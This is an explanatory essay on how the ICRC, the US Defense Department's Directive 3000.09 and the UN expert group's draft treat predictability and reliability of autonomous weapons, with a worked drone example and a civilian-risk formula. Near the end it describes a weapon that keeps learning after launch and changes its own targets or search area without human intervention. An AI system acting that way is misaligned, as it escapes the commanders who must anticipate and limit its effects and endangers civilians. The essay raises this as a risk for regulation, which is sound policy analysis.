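The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable weapons in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest. In a working paper, ICRC (2026) recommends limiting these to targets that are military by nature. That would allow attacks on a tank, but not on a bridge that matters only because an army is using it.

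The US has had its own rules since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must test a weapon until they have "sufficient confidence" that it will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take by itself.

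Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

"Reliable" is one of the directive's five AI principles. It means that an AI system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests the system's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. This definition is closer to trustworthiness than to consistency.

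The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that selects targets for other weapons to strike.

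The UN group's draft of December 2025 would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the laws of war require. Under the draft, "those responsible for their use" must anticipate the weapons' effects and should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

| | ICRC position | US directive, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 |
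|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be predictable | The weapon's effects | Whether it works as anticipated, within the intended time and area | The effects of an attack |
| Who has to predict it | The user | Commanders and trained operators | Those responsible for its use |
| Main evidence | Enough understanding to predict and explain the effects | Realistic tests, including against countermeasures, and senior approval | Legal review, testing and realistic simulations |
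| Status | Proposal for a treaty | Policy for the US military | Provisional draft |

All three rules are about what the weapon does to its targets and surroundings, so a commander does not have to forecast every turn a drone makes. But it is hard to tell from any of them how accurate the forecast must be. The directive leaves this to officials, who must set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

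### The dispute over "predictable" in the UN talks

The UN group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then, paragraph 40(c) of its draft used the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable", and governments disagreed about all four. An automatic transcript of one meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records many of their arguments.

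Ukraine wanted to keep predictability and reliability in the paragraph, calling the wording "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user of a weapon would care about them. Singapore said that some delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what standard of predictability the paragraph required. Several countries proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia noted that the terms have separate technical meanings and argued that a weapon must be predictable enough to inform human judgement. The UK pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

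A delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for a legal institute in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that the laws of war already implicitly require predictability. Before an attack, commanders must take precautions and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be disproportionate, and they can't do either without foreseeing the attack's effects. On this view, the draft already required predictability by banning weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, so a list of labels in paragraph 40(c) added little.

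The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At the meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's chair said at the same meeting that the agreed measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

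If the Utrecht delegate is right, leaving the word "predictable" out of the text would matter little, because commanders would still have to foresee the effects of an attack. Leaving out "traceable" might matter more. The delegate thought traceability was the idea least represented elsewhere in the draft, and proposed a separate rule requiring governments to log what each weapon did. Without those logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad strike came from a software fault or a commander's poor forecast.

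### A consistent weapon in an unforeseen scene

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report published by the UK's Alan Turing Institute, defines predictability as how well someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This definition covers correct results as well as errors. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues argue that even a system with no detectable faults can produce "formally correct (but unwanted)" results that nobody could have foreseen when it went into use.

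In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) draws a similar distinction. A system may perform as well in use as it did in tests, yet its users may still be unable to anticipate its individual actions because they send it into situations they cannot foresee.

Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles an area and dives on the first enemy air-defence radar whose signal it detects. Engineers have played it 500 recorded signals, ten times each, and its response to each recording never varied. The commander expects it to hit a radar that was in an empty field that morning. An hour after launch, the enemy crew moves the radar next to a bus station. The drone detects the signal and attacks, exactly as it would have in the field, and kills people waiting for a bus.

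Nothing in the drone failed. The commander could have predicted that it would attack the first radar it detected, but not who would be standing next to the radar. The drone detected only the radar's signal, so it took no account of bystanders and received the same input at the bus station as in the field. More tests with recorded signals would have confirmed that the drone behaved consistently, but would not have revealed the danger.

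Limits on use can help here. Suppose civilians come dangerously close to a possible target at a constant average rate, r, per square kilometre per hour. If the drone searches an area of A square kilometres for t hours, the chance of this happening at least once is

1 − e^(−rAt)

The table uses a rate of 0.01, or one such event per square kilometre every 100 hours on average.

| Area searched | Time in the air | Chance that civilians come too close |
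|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 0.5% |
| 1 km² | 10 hours | 9.5% |
| 20 km² | 30 minutes | 9.5% |
| 20 km² | 10 hours | 86% |

The drone and its software are the same in every row. A commander who forecasts that no civilians will come near a target is right 99.5% of the time on the shortest and smallest mission, but only 14% of the time on the longest and largest. She can therefore make the weapon's effects easier for her to predict by limiting the mission's duration and area, as the UN draft recommends, without changing the weapon. However, a drone that searches one square kilometre for half an hour may well find no radar.

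According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable trajectory. The same reasoning helps explain this contrast, because although someone can step in front of a bullet too, they usually have only a second or so to do so.

The formula is optimistic in assuming that civilians arrive by chance, because an enemy crew that knows how the drone works may choose the bus station on purpose.

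### Trusting a tool and trusting a comrade

A commander who cannot foresee the situation a weapon will face might still trust it to act well. Heather Roff and David Danks, in a 2018 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, distinguish two kinds of trust that soldiers rely on. The first depends only on predictable behaviour and suits any tool. A soldier trusts her rifle because it fires when she pulls the trigger. The second depends on understanding another party's values, beliefs and dispositions. She may not know how a comrade will get out of an ambush, but she knows what he is trying to achieve and what he would refuse to do.

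Autonomy makes the first kind of trust harder to sustain. A genuinely autonomous weapon adjusts to complex and changing circumstances, so its behaviour depends on things its users do not know. Roff and Danks conclude that such a weapon will not be predictable enough in war to be trusted as a tool. Soldiers would need the second kind of trust, but the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no chance to develop it. Roff and Danks therefore suggest changing those practices.

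The argument is strongest for a weapon that can do many things in many places. A commander who sends a simpler weapon into a small area for half an hour may predict its behaviour well enough to treat it as a tool. It is also unclear how far the second kind of trust can apply to a machine. A soldier can work out a comrade's reasons partly because both are human and have had the same training. Reasoning about a neural network in the same way may mislead her, much as people misjudged the parenting chatbot when they generalised from its mistakes as they would from a person's.

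Still, understanding why a machine acts can be useful without assuming that it has values in any human sense. A commander who knew that the drone attacks the first radar it detects, regardless of what is nearby, would have had good reason to keep it away from towns. The US directive calls for both tests that the weapon functions as anticipated and technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

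### Predictable to the commander, unpredictable to the enemy

An army does not want its enemy to be able to predict its weapons. This need not conflict with the commander's need to predict them, just as an airport dispatcher can know a patrol schedule that is kept from attackers. Suppose ten drones each choose one of 20 approach routes at random just before launch. Any given drone has only a one in 20 chance of taking the route an enemy gunner is watching. The commander cannot predict the routes either, but she does not need to, because she knows what kind of target the drones will attack, in what area, and when they will stop.

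The conflict between predictability and reliability is harder to avoid when the rule for choosing targets is predictable. An enemy who learns that a drone attacks the source of a particular signal can put a cheap transmitter on an empty truck or next to a hospital. Engineers can make the weapon harder to fool by letting it weigh more evidence and adapt to what it finds, but this may also make it harder for the commander to predict. Having the weapon choose at random doesn't solve this if some of its options would be unlawful.

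*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to state that the pace of future warfare and its adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But when people have less time to look at a target before an attack, they have to rely more on forecasts they made earlier.

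Secrecy also leaves other governments with little more than an army's assurances about a weapon, even when the army has good grounds for confidence. Publishing test results would show enemies where the weapon is weak, so the UN draft only encourages governments to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security.

### A ban, or tests and limits?

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The US, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Austria argued at a September meeting that states need legal clarity, because a "myriad" of national interpretations could undermine international law. Russia said at the same meeting that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing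 argument for further restrictions. It also said that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

The two sides' positions overlap. The ICRC would leave many autonomous weapons legal, with limits on their use. By December 2025 the UN group, which works by consensus, had provisionally agreed that nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. The dispute is largely about who decides whether a forecast of those effects is good enough, and whether anyone can make a government abide by that decision.

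People who think testing and limits are enough can reasonably argue that a blanket ban on "unpredictable" weapons would be hard to apply. Any weapon can end up in a situation its user did not expect, so the ban could cover every weapon or none, depending on how strictly the word is read. A drone with a small search area and a short time limit might also put fewer civilians at risk than an artillery barrage, which is not autonomous.

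But tests have limits, even before an enemy looks for situations that the testers missed. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon chooses a wrong target in fewer than one attack in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a mistake, in conditions like those the weapon will face in war. Under the US directive, the department that wants the weapon also decides whether the evidence is sufficient. That kind of review can leave a wrong assumption uncorrected, as happened when Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond to MCAS.

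Taddeo and colleagues propose a middle course based on the safety engineering principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practical". The more serious the consequences of a decision, the less risk they would accept. They also want certification schemes that assess predictability, and they treat people and AI systems as teams. They concede that their framework would not be enough by itself, and someone would still have to judge what is reasonable.

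The case for an outright ban is strongest for weapons that neither tests nor limits can make predictable to their users. A weapon that kept learning after launch could change its own targets or search area, and it would no longer be the system that was tested. In its December draft, the UN group addresses this by asking states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

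The talks have not settled whether any such rule will bind governments. They take place under a convention that has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the members agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

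It would be more useful for the instrument to require a forecast before each attack than to include the word "predictable" or "adequately predictable". The officer who authorises the attack would record what kinds of target the weapon may strike, where and until when, and how many civilians she expects to be nearby. Investigators could then compare her forecast with the weapon's log.
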